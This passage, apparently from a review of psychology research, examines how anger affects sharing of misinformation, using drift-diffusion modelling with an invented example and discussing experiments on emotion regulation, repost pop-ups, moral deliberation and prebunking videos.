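Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to separate haste from a strong preference. The model treats a choice between two options, such as sharing a post or leaving it, as a gradual build-up of evidence. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* describes how a reader might gather this evidence by examining the post, recalling what she knows about the topic and estimating how others would react if she shared it. The evidence therefore includes reasons for wanting to share the post as well as signs that it is true.

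The evidence moves the reader towards one of two boundaries, and she decides when she reaches one. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of one option. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the boundaries. Researchers also call it the decision threshold and treat it as a measure of caution, because a reader needs more evidence to decide when the boundaries are further apart. She may also start closer to one boundary than the other, which means she leans towards that option before weighing any evidence.

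Because the evidence is noisy, a reader sometimes reaches the wrong boundary by chance. If she starts midway and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that she chooses the option the evidence favours is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−av))

Her average decision time is:

(a ÷ 2v) × tanh(av ÷ 2)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The result doesn't include the time she needs to read the post and press a button, which researchers estimate separately.

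Suppose the evidence favours not sharing the post about the taps, with v = 1. When Dana is calm, her boundary separation is 2, so she takes 0.76 seconds on average and shares such posts 12 per cent of the time. If anger cuts the separation to 1.2, she takes 0.32 seconds on average and shares them 23 per cent of the time. She reads the evidence as well as before, but she stops sooner, so chance influences her choice more.

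Anger could also produce the same increase in sharing without making her less cautious, as the last two rows of this invented example show.

| Dana's state | Drift rate against sharing | Boundary separation | Posts shared | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.76 s |
| Less cautious | 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 0.32 s |
| More reason to share | 0.6 | 2 | 23% | 0.90 s |
| Leaning towards sharing at the start | 1 | 2 | 23% | 0.83 s |

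A new reason to share makes Dana slower, because it leaves her reasons for and against sharing more evenly balanced. In the last row, she starts about 30 per cent of the way from the midpoint to the sharing boundary, and takes 0.57 seconds when she shares and 0.92 seconds when she does not. In the other rows, the two choices take equally long.

A very strong wish to share can also make people decide quickly. If the evidence favoured sharing with v = 3 and the boundaries stayed at 2, Dana would decide in 0.33 seconds, about as quickly as in the less cautious case. But she would share almost every time, while a hasty reader's choices are erratic. Researchers therefore have to fit the model to choices and decision times together.

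There is some evidence that the model's quantities correspond to real differences in how people decide. Ratcliff and McKoon report that making a task harder lowers the quality of the evidence, while telling people to be fast or accurate changes how much evidence they require. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources* applied the model to moral judgments by 122 people. Changes in drift rate and bias slowed them down when they judged bad behaviour, and wider boundaries slowed them down when they expected to learn more about the situation.

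### Anger compared with disgust

*Moral anger accelerates misinformation sharing* (Jiang, Yu, Guo and Peng, 2026) reports three experiments in China on anger and sharing. In the first, as Dolan describes it, 223 people read 24 false headlines about actions that ranged from neutral to seriously immoral. Each headline carried a source credibility rating between 0 and 100 per cent. Participants rated the headline's accuracy, the morality of the events, or nothing before saying how willing they were to share it.

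People were more willing to share headlines from credible sources and headlines about serious wrongdoing. Wrongdoing had a particularly large effect on those who had just rated morality. Participants who rated either accuracy or morality relied less on the source's credibility than those who rated nothing. People who ignore a source label may therefore be examining the story itself rather than being careless.

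Which moral question people consider also seems to matter. In *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines*, participants who thought about whether sharing would be ethical became less willing to share fake news, even when it was labeled false. Jiang and colleagues' participants instead thought about whether the events in the story were wrong, which gives people a reason to condemn somebody.

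The second experiment compared anger with disgust. Jiang and colleagues showed 116 university students 18 false headlines about minor or serious wrongdoing, from sources of high or low credibility. One group rated how angry they felt, another rated how disgusted they felt, and a third did a neutral attention rating. The group that rated anger was more willing to share headlines from low-credibility sources than the other two groups. Rating disgust did not increase willingness to share compared with the neutral rating.

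McLoughlin and colleagues scored Twitter replies for outrage as a whole, so their scores can't show which emotion, anger or disgust, is linked to sharing. Jiang and colleagues' prompts help to separate the two because they direct attention to different feelings about the same kind of story.

However, the prompts may not have produced different emotions. A student who rates her anger after reading about a corrupt official may become angrier, or she may only notice anger she already felt. She may also guess that the researchers expect anger to matter. Writing about an infuriating memory would be a stronger manipulation, and Jiang and colleagues used one in their third experiment.

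The difference between anger and disgust is hard to explain by certainty alone. In the Appraisal-Tendency Framework, both emotions usually come with a feeling of certainty, so both should make people judge quickly. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to motives, because anger makes people want to confront wrongdoing while disgust makes them want to avoid it. But a disgusted reader might also decide quickly to scroll past, in which case her willingness to share would not rise even though she had thought less. Response times for disgust would help show whether it also shortens deliberation.

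The anger result also seems to contradict the original experiments on heuristic processing, in which angry people relied more on a source's credibility. The angry feeling itself may have served as the quick cue and competed with the source label. Anger may also have raised students' willingness to share by the same amount for every source, in which case they relied on credibility as much as before.

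### Anger and the decision threshold

In the third experiment, 63 university students wrote about a personal memory that had made them intensely angry. They then said how willing they were to share 36 true and false headlines with labels showing low, ambiguous or high source credibility. Jiang and colleagues fitted drift-diffusion models to the answers and found that anger had lowered the students' decision thresholds but had not changed their truth sensitivity.

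This is the most direct evidence that anger shortens deliberation before sharing. It fits the less cautious row of the invented example better than the other two rows, where Dana's boundaries don't change. The manipulation also came before the headlines, so spotting a falsehood could not have started the students' anger.

How strong this evidence is depends on the comparison, which Dolan doesn't describe. If the same students judged some headlines before writing about their memory and others afterwards, practice could have made them faster. If a separate group wrote nothing, the effect might come from writing about any vivid memory. A comparison with a group that wrote about an ordinary day would rule out practice, but not the effect of dwelling on something upsetting. Dolan also doesn't say how far the threshold fell, so the drop could be much smaller than the one from 2 to 1.2.

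The sample was small, and 36 choices are few for estimating one person's threshold. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by using a hierarchical version of the model, which draws on everyone's data to improve each person's estimate. The small sample is a bigger problem for the finding that truth sensitivity did not change, because the experiment could have missed a modest decrease.

The model may also not suit the task. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) describes it as a model of simple, rapid choices between two options. Deciding whether to share a headline can take several seconds, and a reader may reinterpret the headline in that time. Dolan describes the students' answers as ratings of willingness, which have to be converted into choices between two options before the basic model can use them. Boag et al.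 (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, warn that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions.

The students were angry before they saw any headlines, like Dana after her parking fine, whereas Peng advises the public to pause when a post itself "makes you instantly angry". Researchers usually assume that people set their boundaries before the evidence arrives. Anger that a post provokes could still make people hasty about the next post, but it may affect their decision about the post itself by giving them a new reason to share it.

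Peng also points out that the experiments measured willingness to share and that the results may not apply outside China. They may not apply to every Chinese platform either. In *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 387,486 articles on WeChat, China's largest social media platform, and found that anger tended to limit how far an article spread, although this was anger expressed in the article, not felt by its readers.

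### Unchanged sensitivity and less selective sharing

Even if anger leaves truth sensitivity unchanged, the drift-diffusion model predicts that it will change the proportions of true and false news people share. The next table extends the invented example to two kinds of true headline, with the same drift rates for a cautious reader and a hasty one.

| Headline | Drift rate | Cautious reader shares (a = 2) | Hasty reader shares (a = 1.2) |
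|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1 against sharing | 12% | 23% |
| True but dull | 0.5 against sharing | 27% | 35% |
| True and interesting | 0.5 in favour of sharing | 73% | 65% |

In a hypothetical feed where half the headlines are false and half are true but dull, the cautious reader shares about 2.3 true headlines for every false one, and the hasty reader about 1.5. Sharing discernment is 15 percentage points for the cautious reader and 12 for the hasty one. Both get equally good evidence at every moment, but the hasty reader collects less of it before deciding, so whether a headline is true has less effect on her choice.

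A researcher who recorded only what people shared could easily mistake this for a loss of ability, because the signal detection measure d′ falls from 0.56 to 0.36 in the same example. If the researcher also recorded response times, they could see that the reader had stopped deliberating sooner.

The bottom row of the table shows that haste doesn't always increase sharing. A lower threshold brings every choice closer to even odds, so hasty readers share fewer of the headlines they would normally want to share. Haste should raise sharing overall only if people usually decide against sharing what they see. An experiment in which anger raised willingness to share even the most appealing headlines would suggest that anger had changed readers' motives.

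A lower threshold could also explain why anger increased sharing from low-credibility sources in the second experiment. Suppose a story has the drift rate in the top row of the table when it comes from an unreliable source and the drift rate in the bottom row when it comes from a reliable one. When the reader becomes hasty, the gap between the two shrinks from 61 percentage points to 42. She seems to care less about the source, even though she gives it the same weight as before.

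These figures assume that readers start midway between sharing and not sharing. Alvarez-Zuzek, Grujic and Gallotti (2024), in *Drift Diffusion Model to understand (mis)information sharing dynamic in complex networks*, reanalysed data on online sharing and found an instinctive pull towards sharing misleading news, which further thinking reduced, especially in cautious people. If that is typical, haste does more harm than the table shows, because hasty readers stay closer to their first inclination.

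"Truth sensitivity" also has a narrower meaning here than in studies of belief. The students in Jiang and colleagues' study were deciding whether to share headlines, so the model measured how much a headline's truth affected that decision. A student who knew a headline was false but shared it to mock it would count as insensitive to truth.

### Thinking longer or thinking differently

Lin, Pennycook and Rand (2023) used the same model in *Thinking more or thinking differently?* to study accuracy prompts, which ask people to judge whether one headline is accurate before they decide what to share. Pennycook and Rand (2022) found in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* that these prompts reduce people's intentions to share false headlines. A natural explanation is that the prompts make people think for longer, in which case they should widen people's boundaries in the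 model.

*Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, by Lin, Bear and colleagues, summarizes an analysis of 5,633 people in six studies. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to judge the accuracy of a single headline before deciding what to share. This prompt did not change boundary separation, meaning that people thought for no longer than the control group. It did increase the influence of a headline's truth on the drift rate, meaning that people paid more attention to accuracy while they were thinking.

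Lin and colleagues' sample was almost 90 times as large as the one in Jiang and colleagues' third experiment, so their result is firmer, but they did not make anyone angry. Together, the two papers suggest that anger reduces how much evidence people gather, while accuracy prompts change which evidence they gather.

If so, better attention could make up for haste without slowing anyone down. In the invented example, angry Dana shares the false post 23 per cent of the time. If the drift rate against sharing rose from 1 to 1.67, her sharing rate would return to 12 per cent and her decision time would fall from 0.32 to 0.27 seconds. But the extra attention would have to go to accuracy. Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, found that accuracy prompts did not reduce people's preference for headlines that matched their attitudes, so the prompts may do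 little to counter anger that works through party loyalty.

Lin and colleagues also examined headline accuracy ratings from 7,066 people in 16 countries. In a preliminary analysis of 5 per cent of these data, people who did better on the cognitive reflection test had higher drift rates, while more attentive people had wider boundaries. These results suggest that scores on the reflection test may depend more on how well people use evidence than on how long they take. If so, the test would be a poor way to detect the haste that anger is supposed to cause.

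### Why a fast decision may still be a considered one

A lower threshold is not quite the same as less deliberation, and response time alone is a weaker guide. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows that people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option. After accounting for strength of preference in two datasets, the researchers found that neither type of choice they compared was systematically faster. Someone who shares an infuriating story at once may therefore have an unusually clear preference for sharing it.

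Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that researchers should not label an answer intuitive just because it was fast. They argue that response times are more useful when an experiment creates a conflict and measures how much it slows people down. For example, a description may make Paul sound like a doctor when 99.5 per cent of the people in his group are nurses. In one such experiment, by De Neys and Glumicic, people took about five seconds longer to give the stereotypical answer when the numbers contradicted it. They seem to have noticed the conflict and thought about it, yet still followed the stereotype.

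An equivalent test with news would give angry and calm people headlines that are appealing but come from a source they distrust. If calm people slow down at these headlines and angry people do not, anger has probably stopped the angry people from noticing the conflict or caring about it. A general increase in speed would be less informative. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes that people may respond faster in one condition and still have taken long enough to deliberate. Greenstein and Franklin's angry students, for instance, were faster than the others but still took more than four seconds on average to judge a detail.

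Longer thinking doesn't reliably produce better answers either. In *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017), 391 people's response times on the cognitive reflection test correlated only weakly with their accuracy. *Thinking in Vain* offers an explanation based on evidence accumulation. If people give a stereotype far too much weight, waiting for more evidence mostly brings them more of the same bias. Similarly, if everything an angry partisan recalls counts in favour of sharing a false story about the other party, more time could make her more likely to share it, as the bottom row of the earlier table implies.

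With a lower threshold, angry readers may do the same thinking as calm readers and finish it earlier, rather than switch from deliberation to intuition. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, found that a single process model could account for both kinds of decision among 128 people told to decide in one way or the other. The threshold also should not be equated with impulsiveness in the ordinary sense, because *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution* reports that people's ratings of their own impulsivity did not predict how cautiously they responded.

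### Adding a sad memory

Jiang and colleagues' third experiment would have been a better test of the supposed contrast between anger and sadness if some students had written about a sad memory and others about a neutral one, and all three groups had then judged the same headlines, because the main explanations predict different results for that design.

| Explanation | Effect of an angry memory | Effect of a sad memory |
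|---|---|---|
| Certainty shortens thinking | Lower threshold | Threshold unchanged or higher |
| Arousal shortens thinking | Lower threshold | Threshold unchanged or higher |
| Any upsetting memory distracts people | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| Anger gives people a reason to share | Drift rate or starting point moves towards sharing | No such movement |

If sadness lowered the threshold as much as anger did, the effect would have little to do with anger in particular. If only anger lowered it, that would rule out distraction by upsetting memories in general, but either the certainty or the arousal that comes with anger could still explain the effect. A fourth group, asked to recall a frightening memory, would help to separate those two explanations.

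If a sad group differed from an angry group but not from a neutral one, that would show that anger shortens deliberation, but not that sadness lengthens it. Bodenhausen and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments on stereotyping, as did *The Differential Effects of Anger and Sadness on Intertemporal Choice*, in which people chose between money now and more money later. Participants chose the immediate money less often after an angry prime than after a neutral one (p = 0.023), while sad and neutral primes gave almost the same results (p = 0.88). Anger also shortened response times on the difficult choices, so angry participants were both quicker and more patient, which doesn't fit the idea that fast, angry decisions are always impulsive. However, the statistics imply a sample of only 20 people.

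*I Feel Therefore I Decide*, which used a similar task, found instead that anger, fear, sadness and disgust all made people choose immediate rewards more often, and that the effect was larger for sadness than for anger. Choosing an immediate reward isn't the same as deciding quickly, but the result is a reason not to assume that sad people will be cautious. A sad reader might share a touching false story because the sympathetic replies would comfort her. In the drift-diffusion model, that would appear as a stronger drift towards sharing, even if her threshold stayed high.

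## Whether calming people or making them think changes what they believe and share

If an emotion makes people believe or share falsehoods, reducing it should help. Researchers have asked people to control their feelings, interrupted them just before they shared a post, and taught them to notice emotional manipulation. These studies test practical remedies, but they can also test the competing views of emotion if the remedy worked as intended. If people told to calm down stay as angry as before, researchers can't use their answers to learn what anger does.

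### Hiding a feeling or stepping back from it

Psychologists call attempts to change a feeling or how one shows it emotion regulation. Bago and colleagues tested two kinds in the last three of their four studies. Suppression means keeping a feeling from showing, and reappraisal means thinking about something in a way that makes it less emotional. If the post about the gold taps infuriates Dana while she is on a bus, she could suppress her anger by keeping a straight face, or reappraise the post by reading it as an auditor from another city might.

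In Study 2, 1,007 people from Mechanical Turk judged whether 16 political headlines, half of them true, described real events. One group was told to hide any feelings from a possible onlooker. Another was told to take a detached attitude and think about the headlines in a way that made them feel less emotion. Both groups saw their instruction again after every fourth headline. A control group had no instruction.

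The planned analysis combined the two instructed groups and found no clear improvement in discernment. After looking at a graph of the results, the researchers compared each instructed group separately with the control group, and suppression seemed to help. They calculated that a study of 3,000 people would have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large, and ran two such studies. Study 3 used the same headlines, while Study 4 used newer ones that had scored high for anger, anxiety or amusement in earlier tests and repeated the instruction above every headline.

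| Compared with no instruction | People | Change in discernment (b) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, both instructions combined | 1,007 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Study 2, reappraisal | 676 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Study 2, suppression | 669 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Study 3, suppression | 3,001 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| Study 4, suppression | 3,032 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Studies 2 to 4 pooled, suppression | 6,702 | −0.03 | 0.59 |

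These coefficients describe changes in odds. Suppose a reader believes 80 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones, a gap of 50 points. An effect of 0.34 would widen the gap to about 56 points. The pooled figures imply that any real benefit is probably no larger than 0.1, which would widen the gap to about 52. The early result therefore almost certainly overstated, by chance, how much suppression helps. Inattention probably does not explain the null result, because 94 per cent of the people in Study 4 passed both attention checks and excluding the others changed little.

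### Whether the instructions calmed anyone

Bago and colleagues did not check whether their instructions changed what people felt. They think the instructions probably did, because similar ones have altered people's decisions in other experiments, such as economic games. But people given the suppression instruction only had to hide their feelings, so they could follow it perfectly and still be furious. People filling in an online survey also usually have nobody to hide their feelings from.

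Unlike the instruction to hide emotion, the reappraisal instruction asked people to feel less, but only Study 2 included it. Its estimate is so imprecise that a benefit of up to about 0.4 remains possible. Its wording was also partly new. The original version encouraged people to feel more positive, which Bago and colleagues changed because happiness had been associated with worse discernment in their first study, so earlier successes with reappraisal are only partly reassuring. The large samples settle the question for an instruction to hide emotion, but they provide little evidence about what happens when people feel less of it.

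The competing views make different predictions about what would happen if an instruction did make people calmer.

| View | Expected result of calming people |
|---|---|
| Each emotion brings its own way of thinking | More careful judgment from people who would have been angry, but perhaps not from those who would have been sad |
| Reliance on any emotion raises belief in fake news | Less belief in fake headlines |
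| Anger strengthens party loyalty | Less partisan judgment among people who would have been angry |
| Anger shows that a reader has recognised a falsehood | Little change in belief |
| Anger drives sharing whatever people believe | Less sharing, with little change in belief |

The null result favours the views that anger follows recognition or affects only sharing, but only if the suppression instruction calmed people. If it calmed nobody, every view in the table predicts a null result. The result also does not contradict Martel and colleagues' finding that telling people to rely on emotion raised belief in fake headlines, because people can hide their feelings and still rely on them to decide what is true.

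Bago and colleagues suggest another explanation. Telling people to control their feelings may make them pay attention to those feelings and overlook clues about whether the headline is true. This distraction could cancel out any benefit of being calmer.

They also considered whether the instructions reduced anger more than other emotions. Anger had been associated with better discernment in their first study, so reducing it might have offset the benefit of reducing emotions such as disgust. To check, they divided the headlines from Studies 2 and 3 by how many people in the first study had reported anger at them. If the explanation were right, regulation should have had the worst effect on discernment for the headlines that provoked the most anger. Instead, among those headlines, it improved discernment for concordant ones (b = 0.19, p = 0.04) and made no clear difference for discordant ones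 (b = −0.10, p = 0.23).

This pattern makes sense if readers are angry for different reasons. A false story about the other party's misdeeds may anger a partisan because she believes it, so calming her could help. But if a false story about her own party angers her because she can see it is false, calming her would do little to improve her judgment. The researchers had not planned this analysis and advise caution, and the p-value is not very low for one of several comparisons. The headlines in Study 4 also had anger ratings from earlier tests, so researchers could check whether the pattern appears there.

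### A pop-up before reposting

An instruction at the start of a survey may come too early to affect a decision to share. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, instead tested pop-ups designed to appear when a user of X is about to repost something. A digital nudge is a design feature that steers people towards a choice without removing the others. The pop-ups showed a short message and a pie chart of the emotions that earlier readers of the post had reported.

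In a pilot study, 47 people imagined being someone who had pressed repost in anger, and then saw nine versions of the pop-up. The pie chart alone led only 19 per cent to cancel. Adding a message that encouraged an analytical view raised this to 66 per cent, and adding one about followers instead raised it to 49 per cent. Some of these people knew what the study was for, so the figures are a poor guide to real behaviour. Still, they don't suggest that showing people an emotion is enough on its own.

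The main study recruited 400 regular X users in Japan. They saw invented posts about conflict between men and women or between generations, and said whether they would repost each one. After each misleading post, they saw three pop-ups in random order and said whether they would now repost it, quote it with a comment, or cancel. The table covers people who had first said they would repost.

| Pop-up | Would still repost or quote |
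|---|---|
| Pie chart and "Imagine followers who always smile when they see your posts" | 66.3% |
| Pie chart and a warning that the post may be meant to provoke emotion | 69.8% |
| "Add comment" only, copied from a feature X introduced in 2020 | 77.9% |

The drop from 100 per cent exaggerates the pop-up's effect. Everyone in this analysis had already said they would share, so any change of mind could only reduce sharing. Some people would probably have changed their answer if the researchers had just asked again, but the study had no group without a pop-up to show how many.

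Comparing the pop-ups with one another avoids this problem. The message about followers reduced sharing significantly more than "Add comment" did, while the warning did not. But only 6 to 21 per cent of people, depending on the post, had wanted to share it. The percentages appear to come from fewer than 100 decisions, so the difference between the follower message and "Add comment" is about ten decisions.

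The follower message probably did not work by calming people, either. Emotions became significantly less intense after "Add comment" too, yet it reduced sharing least. The fall in intensity is hard to interpret because the rating scale ran from "weak" to "strong" before the pop-ups and from "weaker" to "stronger" afterwards. Suzuki and Inaba suggest that people may have worried about making their followers uncomfortable, which would be a new reason not to share rather than a loss of anger.

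If anger makes people share before they have thought enough, any pause should help, and all three pop-ups provided one. The follower message had an extra effect, which suggests that what people think about during the pause also matters. Accuracy prompts seem to work similarly, by changing what people consider rather than how long they consider it. But the study can't show that the pop-ups counteracted anger in particular, since people also often reported disgust or sadness at the misleading posts.

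The researchers did not test the pop-ups on true posts. A reminder of smiling followers could discourage someone from sharing an accurate report of a disaster or a crime. Suzuki and Inaba expect little harm, partly because people seldom share sad content, but sad stories spread widely during Mexico's election campaign.

The study measured intentions rather than behaviour. X reported 23 per cent fewer reposts after it introduced the real feature, which suggests that interrupting people can affect what they do. But that figure covers all reposts, and the feature encouraged people to quote posts instead.

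### Asking whether sharing is right

Helping people recognise falsehoods cannot stop those who already recognise them and share them anyway. In *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines*, Effron, Qiu and Shulman reanalysed a UK survey from before the 2019 election to estimate how common this is. People correctly judged a news story to be false in 5,041 responses, and in 17.5 per cent of those they said they would consider sharing it. This includes "maybe" answers, so the proportion with a firm intention was lower.

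Effron and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,509 social media users in the United States and United Kingdom. They mainly tested moral deliberation, in which people list reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical. This task reduced people's intentions to share fake news, even when the news was labeled as false.

In an experiment with 311 people, those who deliberated about something other than morality were about as willing to share fake headlines as those who had no task. Thinking about morality only briefly was less effective than deliberating about it. In a later experiment, 861 Americans saw false headlines about COVID-19, all marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The table shows how much moral deliberation lowered their willingness to share, in standard deviations, compared with no moral prompt and with a simple reminder about morality.

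| Headline | Compared with no moral prompt | Compared with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the reader's politics | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Politically neutral | −0.22 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Goes against the reader's politics | −0.17 | −0.09 (not significant) |

The effect was largest for headlines that matched people's politics. *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread* found that people judged misleading content more acceptable when it matched their beliefs, even when they knew it was misleading. Listing reasons may make it harder for people to excuse such content.

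Despite the labels, people wrongly judged about 20 per cent of the COVID-19 headlines to be true. When Effron and colleagues excluded those answers, moral deliberation still reduced willingness to share headlines that suited people's politics, so the effect did not come only from persuading people that the stories were false.

Another experiment, with 634 people, included true headlines. Participants deliberated about each headline in a first set, then rated a second set without the deliberation task. The averages below, on a seven-point scale, come from the coefficients of the published models.

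| Headlines and task | Willingness to share fake news | Willingness to share real news |
|---|---|---|
| First set, moral deliberation | 1.88 | 2.62 |
| First set, other deliberation | 2.40 | 2.26 |
| Second set, after moral deliberation | 1.96 | 2.52 |
| Second set, after other deliberation | 2.36 | 2.36 |

People who had not considered morality were no more willing to share real news than fake news. Considering morality made people clearly favor sharing real news, mostly by reducing their willingness to share fake news. Much of this difference remained in the second set, although the increase in willingness to share real news was no longer statistically significant. An instruction that only made people more reluctant to share would not have produced this pattern.

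These experiments support the idea that some motives for sharing remain even when people know the truth, which is one part of the view that anger drives sharing regardless of belief. They don't show that anger is one of those motives, because the researchers did not make anyone angry. An angry reader might reach a different moral conclusion. Dana's neighbour could list "people need to know how corrupt he is" as a reason to share the story about the taps, even if he suspects the taps are brass.

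The results also complicate the idea that people share falsehoods because they think too little. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) found in *Fake news, fast and slow* that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not true ones, so thinking longer about whether a story is true can help. But thinking more about a story's accuracy will change little if the reader already knows it is false.

In London Business School's *Reflecting on ethics dampens desire to spread fake news*, Effron says that people seldom think carefully about ethics when they decide what to share. Getting them to do so on a real platform may be difficult. Writing down reasons takes effort, and a task about ethics may reveal which answer the researchers hope for. Most false posts also carry no label, so readers who want to share only honest news still have to identify it.

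### Videos about emotional manipulation

To test these ideas in the field, researchers would need to show people a prompt just as they were about to share an infuriating post, then record what they did. Recent field studies have instead tested short videos that warn people about emotional manipulation before they encounter it, an approach called inoculation or prebunking.

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report two studies that measured what people posted on Twitter. They aimed advertisements at 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misleading content. Half were assigned a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and half a video about how children learn. In the first study, 0.47 per cent of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites. The second found no meaningful reduction in angry,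 fearful or sad posts, or in retweets of them.

Very few people saw the videos, so this null result is less decisive than the size of the study suggests. Twitter showed advertisements to only about 30 per cent of the users on the researchers' lists, and about a quarter of those saw the video, so it reached at most 7.5 per cent of the group. Even if the video had made every viewer share 20 per cent fewer unreliable links, the group's average would have fallen by only 1.5 per cent, from 0.47 per cent of tweets to about 0.463. Roozenbeek and colleagues attribute the null result mainly to this low viewership. They also found that changing the number of hours analysed around the start of the campaign could make an effect appear, vanish or reverse, and they warn against treating such effects as real.

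In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed Instagram users a 19-second video that used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as an example of fearmongering. They tested only viewers who had watched at least half of it. Of those who answered a one-question quiz, 59.6 per cent recognised emotional manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2 per cent of a control group. The gap was similar five months later, though different people were probably answering.

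Part of this gap may come from who answered. The researchers had to reach about four times as many people in the control group to get 403 answers from each group, so the people who had watched the video seem to have been unusually willing to engage with it. The quiz also didn't measure belief or sharing, and people who recognise manipulation may not act on that knowledge. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether such lessons carry over to a feed and found that they had a limited effect.

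The videos also assume that emotional wording makes false claims more convincing, which Phillips and colleagues dispute. If readers already distrust such wording, teaching them to distrust it would help less. A video could therefore fail to change belief even if everyone saw and remembered it. That failure would be evidence against the idea that emotional wording fools people, but it would not show how readers respond when they are already angry before they open the app.
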